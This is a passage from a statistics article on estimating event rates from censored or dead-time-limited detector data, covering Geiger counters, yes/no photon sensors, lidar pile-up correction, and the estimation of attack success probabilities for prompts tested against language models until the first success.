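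Lengthening the run from 99.9 to 100.1 microseconds makes the expectation finite but barely changes the data the experimenter is likely to see. In the longer run, if an event occurs in the first tenth of a microsecond, the tube recovers before the run ends and can briefly detect another. The live time is therefore at least 0.1 microseconds unless a second event arrives, so a single event cannot give an estimate above 10 million per second. The average is still seven times the true rate because this limit is so high.

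For R independent runs of the same length, the analyst should divide the total number of events by the total live time. The total live time can approach zero only if every run records its maximum of m events almost immediately. That requires R × m short waits instead of m. The same integral shows that the estimated rate has a finite expectation exactly when R × m is at least 2, so two runs are enough even if each can record only one event.

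Dvir and colleagues analyse data from a light sensor of this kind, pointed at a rotating fan. In each cycle the sensor is live for 2 microseconds, then dead for 18, and records the time of at most one photon. The estimate from a single cycle, where m = 1, has an infinite expectation, but an exposure of 600 microseconds contains 30 cycles. With at most 30 recorded photons, an unbiased estimate has a relative standard error of at least 1/√30, or 18%.

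### Waits too short to time accurately

The shortest waits have the greatest effect on the estimate and are also the hardest to measure, because the voltage takes time to reach its working level and the electronics take time to register a pulse. If the average wait is 4 microseconds and these delays add half a microsecond, the estimated rate will be 11% too low, no matter how many waits the instrument records.

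DiIanni and colleagues subtract a fixed correction from each wait and switch to a less sensitive tube when the average wait falls below about 6 microseconds. *Radiation measuring apparatus and method*, a later patent by Noback, one of the same inventors, describes a way to avoid setting the correction by hand. The instrument counts waits shorter than 10 microseconds separately. If enough longer waits remain, typically 250 to 500, it ignores the short ones and subtracts 10 microseconds from the rest. Waits of 12, 15 and 28 microseconds then count as 2, 5 and 18.

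This works because exponential waits are memoryless, meaning that if no event has occurred in the first 10 microseconds, the remaining wait has the same distribution as a new one. Discarding short waits without the subtraction would make the average wait too long and the estimated rate too low. A constant delay also cancels out, since it shifts the measured waits without changing their distribution beyond the cutoff.

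In *Extended range geiger counting apparatus and method utilizing a single geiger-mueller tube*, Valentine and Wettroth likewise ignore the period when the voltage is still rising. They then count both pulses and short clock periods, which last 62.5 billionths of a second in one version. They use this method at high radiation levels and ordinary counting at low ones, so one tube can cover a range that previously required two.

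The cutoff can be chosen from the data. *Statistical time analysis for regular events with high count rate* (Nozik, 2018) applies the same correction to the intervals between events and recalculates the rate with longer and longer cutoffs until the rate stops changing. In data from the Troitsk nu-mass experiment, which searches for a hypothetical particle called the sterile neutrino, the dead time was about 6 microseconds, but the estimated rate kept changing until the cutoff reached about 15 microseconds. A pulse that arrived on the tail of an earlier one could fall below the detection threshold, so the detector missed some events even after its dead time had ended. At 15,000 events per second, moving the cutoff from 6 to 15 microseconds discards about 13% of the usable intervals and increases the random error by about 7%.

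The expectation can still be infinite with a cutoff. The waits that remain can again be arbitrarily close to zero after the subtraction, so there must still be at least 2 of them for the expectation to be finite.

An unknown delay makes the requirement stricter. Epstein and Sobel's analysis of life tests includes a minimum lifetime, which may be known or unknown. If it is unknown, the maximum likelihood method estimates it by the shortest wait and measures the others from there, which uses up one wait. With n waits, the estimated rate has an expectation of nλ/(n − 2), which is finite only if n is at least three.

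### Dropping the runs without an event

At low rates, the main danger is that the instrument drops runs that end before any event occurs. Every remaining wait is then shorter than the cap c on run length, so recorded events divided by recorded time can't fall below 1/c, however low the true rate is.

For rare events, the estimate settles near 2/c. An event that is unlikely to happen within the cap is almost equally likely to come at any moment before it, so the waits in the surviving runs average about c/2. More exactly, their mean is

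1/λ − c / (e^(λc) − 1)

With a cap of 100 seconds and a large number of recorded events, the results are:

| True rate per second | Share of runs with an event | Estimate after dropping empty runs | Estimate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.0518 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 0.0239 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 0.0203 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 0.0200 | 200 |

The true rate falls by a factor of 100 between the second and fourth rows, but the estimate falls by only 16%. More data cannot correct this, because additional successful runs have the same distribution of waits.

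Noback's instrument avoids the problem by including the unfinished wait at the end of each collection period in the total time. This is censoring, as defined in the first section. If the instrument ignored every 1.7-second period without a pulse, it would show about 1.2 events per second near a source that produces one every 100 seconds.

Miernik studies the same bias in experiments that record decays only within a limited time window. Miernik recommends a window longer than five lifetimes to keep the error in the mean lifetime below 5%. Choosing that window requires a rough idea of the lifetime in advance. For shorter windows, Miernik uses the continuous-time version of the correction in the first section, with 1 − e^(−λc) as the divisor.

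Miernik's conclusion that this method gives unbiased estimates is too strong for very small samples. As in the first section, the corrected likelihood peaks at a rate of zero if the recorded waits average c/2 or more. This happens in 7.6% of cases with a single recorded decay and a window of five lifetimes, and in nearly half of cases if the event is rare within the window.

Even a correct likelihood cannot recover most of the information in the discarded runs. Suppose the true rate is 0.001 per second, the cap is 100 seconds, and the experimenter wants a standard error of about half the true rate. With the empty runs included, it takes about four events, or roughly 42 runs. Without them, the experimenter has to infer the rate from a slight excess of early events over late ones, which takes about 4,800 recorded events, or some 50,000 runs.

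## A light sensor that records at most one photon per exposure

Some light sensors don't record the time to the first event, only whether at least one photon arrived during an exposure. *Bits from Photons* compares this with photographic film, in which light either hits or misses each silver-halide grain, and the density of exposed grains shows the brightness. *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events* (2026) describes digital cameras that take about 100,000 of these yes/no frames per second.

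Yes/no sensors are simpler to build than sensors that measure arrival times. According to Dvir and colleagues, putting timing circuits in every pixel uses more power, costs more to make and produces more data, and current yes/no sensors have much higher resolution. However, the rate estimate from a yes/no sensor can be infinite at quite ordinary brightness.

### Three records of the same light

A single-photon avalanche diode can run freely, recording the time of every photon it detects outside its dead time τ. It can also work in B separate exposures. In each exposure, it is sensitive for a time s, records at most one photon, and then recovers before the next. It records either the time of the first photon or only whether it detected one.

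Let N be the number of recorded photons. For a free-running sensor, the maximum likelihood estimate is the live-time formula for the Geiger counter:

estimated λ = N / live time

*Passive Inter-Photon Imaging* (2021) calculates the live time as the larger of T − Nτ and t_N − (N − 1)τ, where T is the length of the run, N the number of photons recorded, τ the dead time after each photon, and t_N the time of the last photon. This expression holds whether the run ends while the sensor is live or during dead time.

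With the time of the first photon in each exposure, the live time consists of the N waits and the full length of the empty exposures:

estimated λ = N / (sum of the waits + (B − N) × s)

Yes/no data contain no waits. An exposure is empty with probability e^(−λs), and the best estimate of that probability is the share of empty exposures, (B − N)/B. Setting the two equal and solving for λ gives

estimated λ = ln(B / (B − N)) / s

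The logarithm corrects for exposures in which several photons arrived but were counted as one. If half of the exposures have a hit, the estimate is 0.69 photons per exposure instead of 0.5. The ultraviolet telescope on the AstroSat satellite counts photons that land close together in one frame as one, so its counts need this correction. *Additional Calibration of the Ultra-Violet Imaging Telescope on board AstroSat* (2020) infers the true count from the share of frames without a count and also adjusts for blur.

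To compare the three records, suppose ten photons reach a sensor within 1,000 nanoseconds, at 40, 75, 190, 260, 330, 385, 530, 620, 710 and 870. The dead time is 100 nanoseconds. In the second and third modes, the sensor makes five exposures of 100 nanoseconds, starting at 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800. The last column shows the result if an eleventh photon arrives at 450.

| Record | Data from ten photons | Estimate, millions per second | Estimate with an eleventh photon |
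|---|---|---|---|
| All event times | 6 photons in 400 ns of live time | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| First time in each exposure | 4 photons in 290 ns of live time | 13.8 | 20.8 |
| Yes or no | 4 hits in 5 exposures | 16.1 | Infinite |

With so few photons, all three estimates are rough. But the extra photon fills the only empty exposure, and the yes/no estimate becomes infinite.

### When every exposure has a hit

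The probability that all B exposures have a hit is (1 − e^(−λs))^B. When this happens, the likelihood increases with λ without limit on λ, so the estimate is infinite, as it is for a Geiger counter that reports only a total and reaches its maximum. This outcome has positive probability at any positive rate, so the estimate's expectation is also infinite, however many exposures the sensor makes. The previous section showed that with first-event times, two exposures are enough for a finite expectation.

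In a long run, the Geiger counter saturates only at extreme rates, while a yes/no sensor saturates at much lower ones. With ten exposures, the probability that every exposure records a photon is about 1% at one expected photon per exposure, 23% at two and 60% at three.

Koerner (2023) points out in *The impact of frame quantization on the dynamic range* that the largest finite estimate comes from a series with a single empty exposure. For B exposures, that estimate is ln B photons per exposure, or 2.3 for ten exposures. The next-largest estimate for ten exposures is 1.6, from eight hits.

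Dropping the saturated series would therefore make the estimate too low. At a true value of three photons per exposure, the finite estimates from ten exposures average 2.1, and none can exceed 2.3. In the previous section, dropping runs without an event made the estimate too high.

Ordinary camera pixels also saturate, because they can accumulate charge only up to a fixed capacity. *High Flux Passive Imaging with Single-Photon Sensors* (2019) likewise treats the estimated brightness as infinite when a pixel is full. With a yes/no sensor, however, no particular brightness guarantees saturation. Koerner calculates that a series of 1,000 frames saturates with probability 37% at 6.91 expected photons per frame, and 50% at 7.28.

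### How fast the errors grow

Dvir and colleagues derive the smallest standard error that an unbiased estimate can have in each mode. For yes/no data it is

√(e^(λs) − 1) / (s√B)

and for first-event times it is

λ / √(B × (1 − e^(−λs)))

At low brightness, the two nearly agree, because few exposures contain more than one photon and the time of a lone photon adds little. At high brightness, the first grows exponentially with λ and the second only in proportion to λ. For 100 exposures, the minimum errors as a percentage of the true rate are:

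| Expected photons per exposure | Yes/no | First-event times | Chance that yes/no data saturate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 32% | Negligible |
| 1 | 13% | 13% | Negligible |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 51% |
| 10 | 148% | 10% | 99.5% |

The relative error for yes/no data is smallest at about 1.59 expected photons per exposure, when roughly 80% of exposures have a hit. The error grows in dimmer light because there are too few hits, and in brighter light because there are too few empty exposures. With first-event times, extra brightness doesn't increase the error, because the waits keep getting shorter even after every exposure has a hit.

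A free-running sensor does even better in bright light because it can detect another photon as soon as it recovers. If each exposure lasts as long as the dead time, it can record about twice as many photons in the same period, which reduces the minimum error by a factor of about 1.4. Its error also grows in proportion to the rate.

The yes/no figures in the table are too optimistic at high brightness. In Koerner's example of 1,000 frames with 11.85 expected photons each, the formula gives a standard error of 100% of the true value, which suggests a poor but usable measurement, but 99.3% of such series saturate. Strictly speaking, the bound doesn't apply to any yes/no estimate, because none is exactly unbiased. The average of any function of N is a polynomial in the hit probability p, but the expected number of photons, −ln(1 − p), is not. The bound is still a useful guide when B is large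 and saturation is very unlikely.

Dvir and colleagues checked their results by simulation, with 65,536 runs at the lowest rate and 4,096 at the highest. The standard deviations of the maximum likelihood estimates were generally above the theoretical minimum. The researchers ended the yes/no curve near three expected photons per exposure, where at least 1% of the simulated runs had saturated, because saturated runs give infinite estimates and a standard deviation can't include them. Continuing the curve without those runs would have been misleading. In very bright light, nearly all the remaining runs have exactly one empty exposure and give the same estimate, so the standard deviation would shrink even though the data were becoming useless.

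### What long records guarantee

Jorgensen and Johnson prove that, for detectors with non-paralysable dead time, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true value as the record grows. Its errors approach a normal distribution with the smallest spread that theory allows. The result holds even if the experimenter switches the detector on and off in response to earlier detections, provided that, at each point in a repeating cycle, the fraction of cycles in which the detector is live approaches a fixed value.

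This is consistent with the infinite expectation of the yes/no estimate. At three expected photons per exposure, the chance of saturation falls from 60% with ten exposures to 0.6% with 100 and less than one in 10^22 with 1,000. Almost every long record therefore gives a good estimate, although the expectation is infinite at every length. Jorgensen and Johnson also assume that the rate lies between known finite limits, so in their setting a saturated record would give the upper limit instead of infinity. Their theorem describes the distribution of the errors, and they note that proving that the mean squared error converges would need a further argument.

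They also tested how long a record has to be, using a simulated lidar with one signal photon and three background photons expected per laser pulse. The errors in the maximum likelihood estimates of the signal's strength, its delay and the background came close to the theoretical minimum after about 1,000 pulses. With half as many, the result depended on where the search for the maximum began, because the likelihood had several peaks. A calculation that ignored the dead time put the minimum mean squared error about 75% too low.

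### Avoiding saturation

Taking more exposures of the same length reduces the chance of saturation but extends the measurable range very slowly. With B exposures, the largest finite estimate is ln B photons per exposure, so taking ten times as many raises it by only 2.3. Koerner calculates that a sensor would need 140,085 exposures to reach 11.85.

Shorter exposures are much more effective. Splitting ten exposures with three expected photons each into 100 exposures with 0.3 each, over the same total sensing time, lowers the chance of saturation from 60% to about one in 10^59. The minimum relative error drops from 46% to 20%, close to the 18% of an ideal counter that records every photon. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2011) prove in *Bits from Photons* that, in general, a yes/no sensor approaches the precision of an ideal one as the light is divided among more exposures or pixels.

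A real sensor cannot shorten its exposures indefinitely, because it has to recover after each one. If this dead time is much longer than the exposure, most of the light arrives while the sensor is off. Koerner adds that power consumption and data transmission also limit the number of frames. Dimming the light also prevents saturation, but it loses photons.

If the data have already saturated, the analyst can report a lower limit on the expected number of photons per exposure, as with the Geiger counter. If that number were below 1.35, ten out of ten exposures would record a hit less than 5% of the time.

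Another option is to adjust the counts. Jorgensen and Johnson add ½ to the number of hits and 1 to the number of opportunities to get starting values for their lidar estimates. Ten hits in ten exposures then give an estimated hit probability of 10.5/11, or 3.1 photons per exposure. The adjustment makes the estimate's expectation finite, but the result for saturated data depends on the constants. Adding 1 and 2 instead would give 2.5. With ½ and 1, the estimate from ten exposures can't exceed 3.1. It averages 2.6 when the true value is three, and only 3.0 when the true value is five.

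Recording when the first photon arrives in each exposure avoids these difficulties. If ten one-microsecond exposures each detect a photon, the yes/no record is the same however long the waits were. With the times recorded, an average wait of 0.3 microseconds gives an estimate of 3.3 million photons per second, and an average of 0.05 microseconds gives 20 million.

### Using the wrong recording model

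Timed data help only if the analysis uses the correct live time. Dvir and colleagues showed this with the recording of a rotating fan from the previous section, in which each cycle had 2 microseconds of sensing and 18 of dead time. They reconstructed the image by combining the likelihood of the data with a diffusion model, a neural network trained on synthetic pictures of fans. The reconstruction failed when they used the likelihood for a free-running sensor.

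Suppose one pixel records three photons in 30 cycles, after waits that total 3 microseconds. The other 27 cycles add 54 microseconds of live time, so the correct estimate is 3/57 per microsecond, or about 53,000 per second. The free-running formula subtracts only three dead times from the total of 600 microseconds, leaving 546 microseconds of live time and an estimate of about 5,500 per second, about a tenth of the correct figure. Even if all 30 cycles recorded a photon, the formula would give only 500,000 per second, however short the waits were.

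In simulations with equal sensing and dead times, the same mistake made the estimate level off at one photon per dead time as the brightness increased. Dvir and colleagues also tried the opposite mismatch, applying the yes/no formula to free-running data. Those estimates saturated early. The last finite ones levelled off at about 3.9 photons per exposure, which is the natural logarithm of 50, the number of exposures the formula assumed.

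Treating timed exposures as yes/no data discards the waiting times, which protect against saturation, but it does not misstate how long the sensor was live.

### Early photons that hide later ones

So far the brightness has been constant. In lidar, it changes after each laser pulse, and the delay of the returning photons gives the distance to the target, at about 15 centimetres per nanosecond. A computer divides the time after each pulse into narrow bins and counts the photons in each bin over many pulses, and the target should appear as a peak in the counts.

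If the sensor records only the first photon after each pulse, an early photon prevents it from recording a later one. The counts then shift towards the early bins, a distortion called pile-up. Rapp, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Dead Time Compensation for High-Flux Ranging*, warn that the word also describes overlapping electrical pulses, which is a separate problem.

Suppose background light gives a 10% chance of at least one photon in each bin. Out of 1,000 pulses, about 100 produce a hit in the first bin. Only the remaining 900 or so can produce a hit in the second, so it receives about 90, and the third receives about 81. The recorded counts fall from bin to bin even though the light is constant.

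Coates published a correction in 1968. It divides the hits in each bin by the number of pulses that had no hit in any earlier bin:

| Time bin | Pulses still without a hit | Expected hits | Corrected chance | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 810 | 81 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 135 | 13.5 | 10% | 2.6 |

This is also the maximum likelihood estimate. Each pulse that reaches a bin with no earlier hit counts as one attempt with that bin's success probability, so the likelihood separates into one factor per bin, and hits divided by attempts maximizes each factor. The same calculation gives a survival curve for prompts in a benchmark that stops attacking each prompt after its first success.

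Suppose that light reflected from the target raises the chance in bin 20 to 25%. About 34 of the 135 remaining pulses produce a hit there, far fewer than the 100 in the first bin. Choosing the bin with the highest raw count would therefore place the target much too close. After the correction, the estimated chance of a hit is 25% in bin 20 and 10% in the other bins, which makes the target visible.

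The estimated average number of photons in a bin is ln(a/b), where a is the number of pulses without a hit before the bin and b is the number still without a hit after it. For the first bin this is ln(1,000/900), or 0.105 photons. This is the yes/no formula with the remaining pulses as exposures, and it can saturate in the same way. If every remaining pulse has a hit in one bin, the estimate for that bin is infinite and the later bins have no data.

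The correction removes the distortion but cannot recover the hidden photons. *Photon-Flooded Single-Photon 3D Cameras* (Gupta, Ingle and colleagues, 2019) shows that in strong background light, the corrected values for late bins become so noisy that the target is hard to find. If the background chance in the example were 30% per bin, only about one pulse in 1,000 would reach bin 20 without a hit. *Signal Processing Based Pile-up Compensation for Gated Single-Photon Avalanche Diodes* (2018) reduces this noise by adding prior assumptions about the signal, which introduces some bias.

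A common precaution is to dim the light until only 1–5% of pulses produce a hit. This makes pile-up negligible but loses most of the signal. Gupta and colleagues instead choose the brightness that maximizes the chance of a hit in the last bin, where a hit is least likely. When background light dominates, that brightness is about one expected photon per pulse, so roughly 63% of pulses produce a hit. Combined with Coates's correction, it measured depth up to ten times more precisely than the usual rule in their tests.

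Coates's method assumes that the sensor is ready at the start of every pulse, but Rapp and colleagues point out that in modern free-running systems the dead time after a late photon can extend into the next pulse. The number of pulses without an earlier hit is then the wrong divisor, because the sensor may have been dead for some of them. *Asynchronous Single-Photon 3D Imaging* (2019) generalizes the method to sensors that start at different points in the laser cycle, dividing the hits in each bin by the number of cycles in which the sensor could have recorded a photon there. Varying the starting point also changes which bins come last, so pile-up no longer affects distant targets most.

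## One prompt attacked until the first success

Each attempt on a prompt has two possible outcomes, success or failure, like one exposure of the light sensor in the previous section. The sensor makes a fixed number of exposures, and the number of hits varies. A tester who stops at the first success always has exactly one success, and the number of attempts, N, varies instead.

The maximum likelihood estimate of the success probability p is 1/N, provided that attempts are independent and p stays the same. Both conditions are plausible if the tester sends an unchanged prompt in a new conversation each time. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* that attempts may not be independent when a user asks a chatbot to regenerate a response, because the new response may depend on earlier ones. The conditions can also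 fail for the adaptive attacks mentioned in the first section. When they fail, 1/N does not estimate any single probability.

### The average of 1/N

To find the expectation of 1/N, which is finite because the estimate never exceeds 1, multiply each possible value 1/n by its probability, p(1 − p)^(n−1), and add the results:

E(1/N) = p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + (1 − p)³/4 + …]

Multiplying the bracket by 1 − p turns it into the standard series for −ln(p). The bracket therefore equals −ln(p) / (1 − p), and

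E(1/N) = −p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

| True p | Average of 1/N | Average divided by p | Median of 1/N divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00092 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000138 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

Rare early successes cause the inflation. A run succeeds on the first attempt with probability p and then gives an estimate of 1, so these runs contribute p to the average. This equals the true value, so everything the other runs add is bias. At p = 0.0001, only one run in 1,000 succeeds within ten attempts, but these runs supply nearly a third of the average. Their estimates lie between 0.1 and 1, at least 1,000 times the true value. The standard deviation of 1/N at this p is 0.013, or 128 times the true value.

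Each tenfold drop in p adds about 2.3 to the inflation, so it grows without limit as p falls. This growth corresponds to the infinite expectation of 1/T for a continuous wait. Suppose events arrive at a rate λ and each attempt lasts a short time δ, so that p is about λδ and the estimated rate is 1/(Nδ). The estimate's average is about −ln(λδ) times the true rate, and this average tends to infinity as δ shrinks. The 13.8 in the last row is also the average that a clock with microsecond ticks gave for a source of one event per second.

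Capping the number of attempts reduces the inflation but doesn't make individual estimates any better. With p = 0.0001 and a cap of 100, the average estimate falls from 9.2 to 5.2 times the true value if unsuccessful runs count as zero. But 99% of the estimates are zero, and the rest are at least 100 times the true value.

### Other quantities from the same record

Whether the estimate is biased depends on which quantity the tester wants to estimate. The average of N is 1/p, so N is an unbiased estimate of the expected number of attempts per success. It is still imprecise, since if p is 0.002, N averages 500 with a standard deviation of almost 500.

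Two other common quantities have estimates with an infinite expectation at every positive p. The tester would estimate the odds of success, p/(1 − p), as 1/(N − 1). The estimate of the rate −ln(1 − p), which the previous section used for photons per exposure, is ln(N/(N − 1)). Both estimates are infinite when the first attempt works, which happens with probability p.

No formula based on N gives an unbiased estimate of the odds or the rate. As p approaches 1, N is almost always 1, so the average of any estimate approaches the value that the formula assigns to N = 1. If that value is finite, the average cannot match the odds or the rate, which both grow without limit. Lengyel proves more generally, in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, that only functions of p with a power series around p = 1 have an unbiased estimate. The same argument applies when testing stops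 after any planned number of successes.

Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, avoids this problem by waiting for failures as well. In the smallest version, the tester continues until the third success, at attempt N₁, then starts a second series and continues until its first failure, at attempt N₂ of that series. The estimate 2N₂/(N₁ − 1) is finite in every run and unbiased for the odds. When successes are rare, the second series almost always ends after one attempt.

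When success is rare, these distinctions hardly affect an individual result. With N = 500, the estimated probability is 0.002, the estimated odds are 0.002004 and the estimated rate is 0.002002. But only the estimated probability has a finite expectation, because the estimated odds and rate are infinite when the first attempt succeeds, which happens in about one run in 500.

The logarithm of p behaves better. Mendo gives an unbiased estimate of it for two or more successes, and the formula also holds for one:

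estimated ln(p) = −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For N = 500, the estimated logarithm of p is −6.79, which corresponds to a p of about 1 in 890. For small p, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 1.28, equivalent to a factor of 3.6 in p. Averaging the estimated logarithms across repeated runs on one prompt therefore gives a stable answer, whereas an average of 1/N depends heavily on a few early successes. However, converting a single estimated logarithm back into a probability gives a biased estimate of p.

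### The only unbiased estimate of p

For p itself, an unbiased estimate from one success does exist, but it is useless. Let f(n) be the estimate that a tester reports when the first success comes at attempt n. If f is unbiased, then for every p between 0 and 1

f(1) × p + f(2) × p(1 − p) + f(3) × p(1 − p)² + … = p

Dividing by p and writing q for 1 − p gives

f(1) + f(2)q + f(3)q² + … = 1

This must hold for every q between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, the left side approaches f(1), so f(1) = 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by q leaves f(2) + f(3)q + … = 0, so f(2) = 0 by the same reasoning. Repeating this step shows that all later values are zero. Therefore, the only unbiased estimate is 1 if the first attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, as Lengyel also notes.

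Under the unbiased estimate, a tester who first succeeds at attempt 500 would have to report a probability of zero, although the success proves that p is positive. The estimate depends only on whether the first attempt succeeds, not on how many attempts follow. Statistical software may not calculate it. For example, the documentation for the R function *egeom*, in the EnvStats package, states that the unbiased method is not available for a single observation.

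A confidence interval is more useful here. If the first attempt works, the estimate 1/N is 1, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 1, so one early success does not show that a prompt usually works. Converting the endpoints gives an interval for the odds, the rate or 1/p, because the interval depends only on which values of p are compatible with N.

### Continuing to further successes

In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, Haldane (1945) considered a similar problem in counting blood cells. Someone who counts 1,000 cells might find that a common type makes up 20 ± 1.3% of them and a rare type 1 ± 0.31%. The first figure is more precise than many purposes require, while the second does not differ significantly from an estimate of 2%. One cannot choose a suitable sample size without a rough idea of p beforehand.

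Haldane's remedy was to continue until a preset number of successes r, with r at least 2. If success r comes at attempt N, the estimate is

estimated p = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Statisticians call this design inverse binomial sampling. The last attempt is always a success, because the tester stops at the rth success. The other r − 1 successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the first N − 1 attempts, so given N, the probability that the first attempt succeeded is (r − 1)/(N − 1). Averaged over all values of N, this probability must equal p, the overall probability that the first attempt succeeds, so the estimate is unbiased.

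The same reasoning explains the failure with r = 1. The only success is at attempt N, so the first attempt succeeded if N is 1 and failed otherwise. With a second success, several orders are possible, and Haldane's formula averages over them. According to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008), the formula has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate from this design.

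A tester with a limited budget can also cap the run at c attempts. If the run reaches the cap with k successes, where k is less than r, those successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the c attempts, so the estimate is k/c. The estimator stays unbiased if the tester uses k/c for these runs and Haldane's formula for the others.

Even two successes greatly reduce the bias of the ordinary estimate, r/N. Mendo quotes a bound from which it follows that r/N averages less than r/(r − 1) times the true value. With r = 2, it is less than twice too high on average however small p is, whereas the inflation of 1/N has no limit. Precision takes longer to improve:

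| Successes r | Expected attempts if p = 0.002 | Standard error of Haldane's estimate, relative to p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 229% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 99% |
| 6 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 24% |
| 102 | 51,000 | 10% |

For r = 2, the squared relative error is exactly −ln(p)/(1 − p) − 1, which is the inflation of 1/N minus one, so it grows without limit as p falls. For r ≥ 3, the relative error stays below 1/√(r − 2) at every p.

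The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies Haldane's method to rare species of fish. In its example, the twentieth rare fish is the ten-thousandth fish caught, so the estimate is 19/9,999, or 0.0019. It gives errors of 141% for r = 2 and 87% for r = 3, but the approximation it uses understates the error when r is this small. For a very rare species, the true error is far above 141% for r = 2 and close to 100% for r = 3. The approximation is accurate to about one percentage point when r is six or more.

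### A fixed number of attempts

The simplest alternative is to make a fixed number of attempts and divide successes by attempts. This estimate is unbiased for any number of attempts, even one. Its relative error, however, depends strongly on p:

| True p | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | Relative error with 10,000 attempts | Expected attempts to reach 20 successes | Relative error with 20 successes |
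|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 2% | 100 | 21% |
| 0.002 | 20 | 22% | 10,000 | 24% |
| 0.00002 | 0.2 | 224% | 1,000,000 | 24% |

Fixing the number of successes lets the tester know the precision in advance but not the number of attempts, whereas fixing the number of attempts does the reverse. In the last row, 82% of 10,000-attempt series would contain no successes, and waiting for 20 successes would take a million attempts on average. Mendo points out that no fixed sample size can guarantee a given relative accuracy for every p.

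The designs also differ in which quantities they can estimate without bias. Lengyel cites a theorem of Kolmogorov's that a fixed number n of attempts allows unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less. These polynomials include p but not 1/p, which a tester who stops at the first success can estimate without bias.

### One success in 500 attempts, under two plans

In the first section, two testers each had 499 failures followed by a success. One had planned to stop at the first success and the other to make exactly 500 attempts. Their results compare as follows:

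| Result | Plan: stop at first success | Plan: exactly 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood estimate | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Average of that estimate if p is 0.002 | 0.0125 | 0.002 |
| Unbiased estimate | 0 | 0.002 |
| Exact 95% confidence interval | 0.00005 to 0.0074 | 0.00005 to 0.0111 |
| Chance of so few successes, or so long a wait, if p is 0.008 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Bayesian average of p, uniform prior | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |

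The lower confidence limits agree because "at least one success in 500 attempts" and "first success no later than attempt 500" describe the same event. The first tester's upper limit is the p at which 499 failures in a row have a probability of 2.5%. The second tester's upper limit is the p at which at most one success in 500 attempts has a probability of 2.5%. It is higher because its condition also includes sequences whose only success came before attempt 500.

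The fifth row shows a significance test of whether p could be as high as 0.008. The first tester would reject that value at the usual 5% threshold and the second would not, although both saw the same responses in the same order.

The same discrepancy arises with radioactive decay. If an experimenter waits for the first event and it comes at time t, the exact 95% interval for the rate extends to 3.69/t. If the experimenter instead fixes the exposure time at t and records one event, the interval extends to 5.57/t. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, a paper for physicists, discusses such cases as the "stopping rule paradox".

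### The dispute over stopping rules

The plan changes the likelihood by at most a constant factor, which does not affect which values of p fit better than others. For the first tester, the likelihood is p(1 − p)^499. For the second, it is the same if the record includes the order of the attempts, or 500 times as large if the record gives only the total, since the success could have come at any of 500 positions. The stopping rule principle extends this to evidence in general. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) defines it as the principle that the same data give the same evidence about a hypothesis whatever rule ended the experiment.

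A Bayesian multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a distribution of plausible values of p chosen before seeing the data. If both testers start from the same prior, they reach the same conclusion. With a uniform prior, for example, both obtain an average p of 0.0040 and a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0111. Bias and confidence intervals depend on results that could have occurred but did not, and the testing plan determines which results those are. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), written for physicists, points out that the concept of bias does not exist in the pure Bayesian framework.

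In *Economy in Sampling* (1945), the statistician George Barnard replied to Haldane that the new method was a special case of a theory in use since 1943. Barnard later proposed that stopping rules are irrelevant. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, heard the idea from Barnard in 1952 and at first considered it a scandal. By the time of the discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Savage could hardly believe that anyone resisted it, while Barnard had come to think that it held only in certain circumstances.

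In that discussion, Peter Armitage objected that an investigator who stops as soon as the data look sufficiently unlike a hypothesis will mislead anyone who does not know about the rule. Savage replied that no stopping rule can make strong evidence for a false hypothesis likely. If one hypothesis is true, the chance of ever obtaining data that favour a particular rival by a factor of ten or more is at most one in ten. In an attack test, the chance is well below this limit. Suppose the true p is 0.0001 and the rival value is 0.01. A first success favours the rival by a factor of ten or more only if it comes within 232 attempts, which happens in 2.3% of runs.

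This argument applies to someone who believes the prior. Many analysts instead use a default prior for convenience, and *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that the stopping rule can then cause problems. The uniform prior, for example, gives values of p below 0.0001 a probability of only 1 in 10,000, which is far too low for a tester who expects successes to be that rare. When p is that small and the tester stops at the first success, the 95% interval from the uniform prior lies entirely above p in about 22% of runs.

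Some default priors depend on the stopping rule, so a Bayesian who uses one takes that rule into account. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show this for Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a fixed number of attempts but to 1/(p√(1 − p)) for a fixed number of successes. For the record of 500 attempts, the first version gives an average p of 0.0030 and the second 0.0020. The second version gives a 95% interval from 0.00005 to 0.0074, almost the same as the exact confidence interval for a tester who stopped at the first success.

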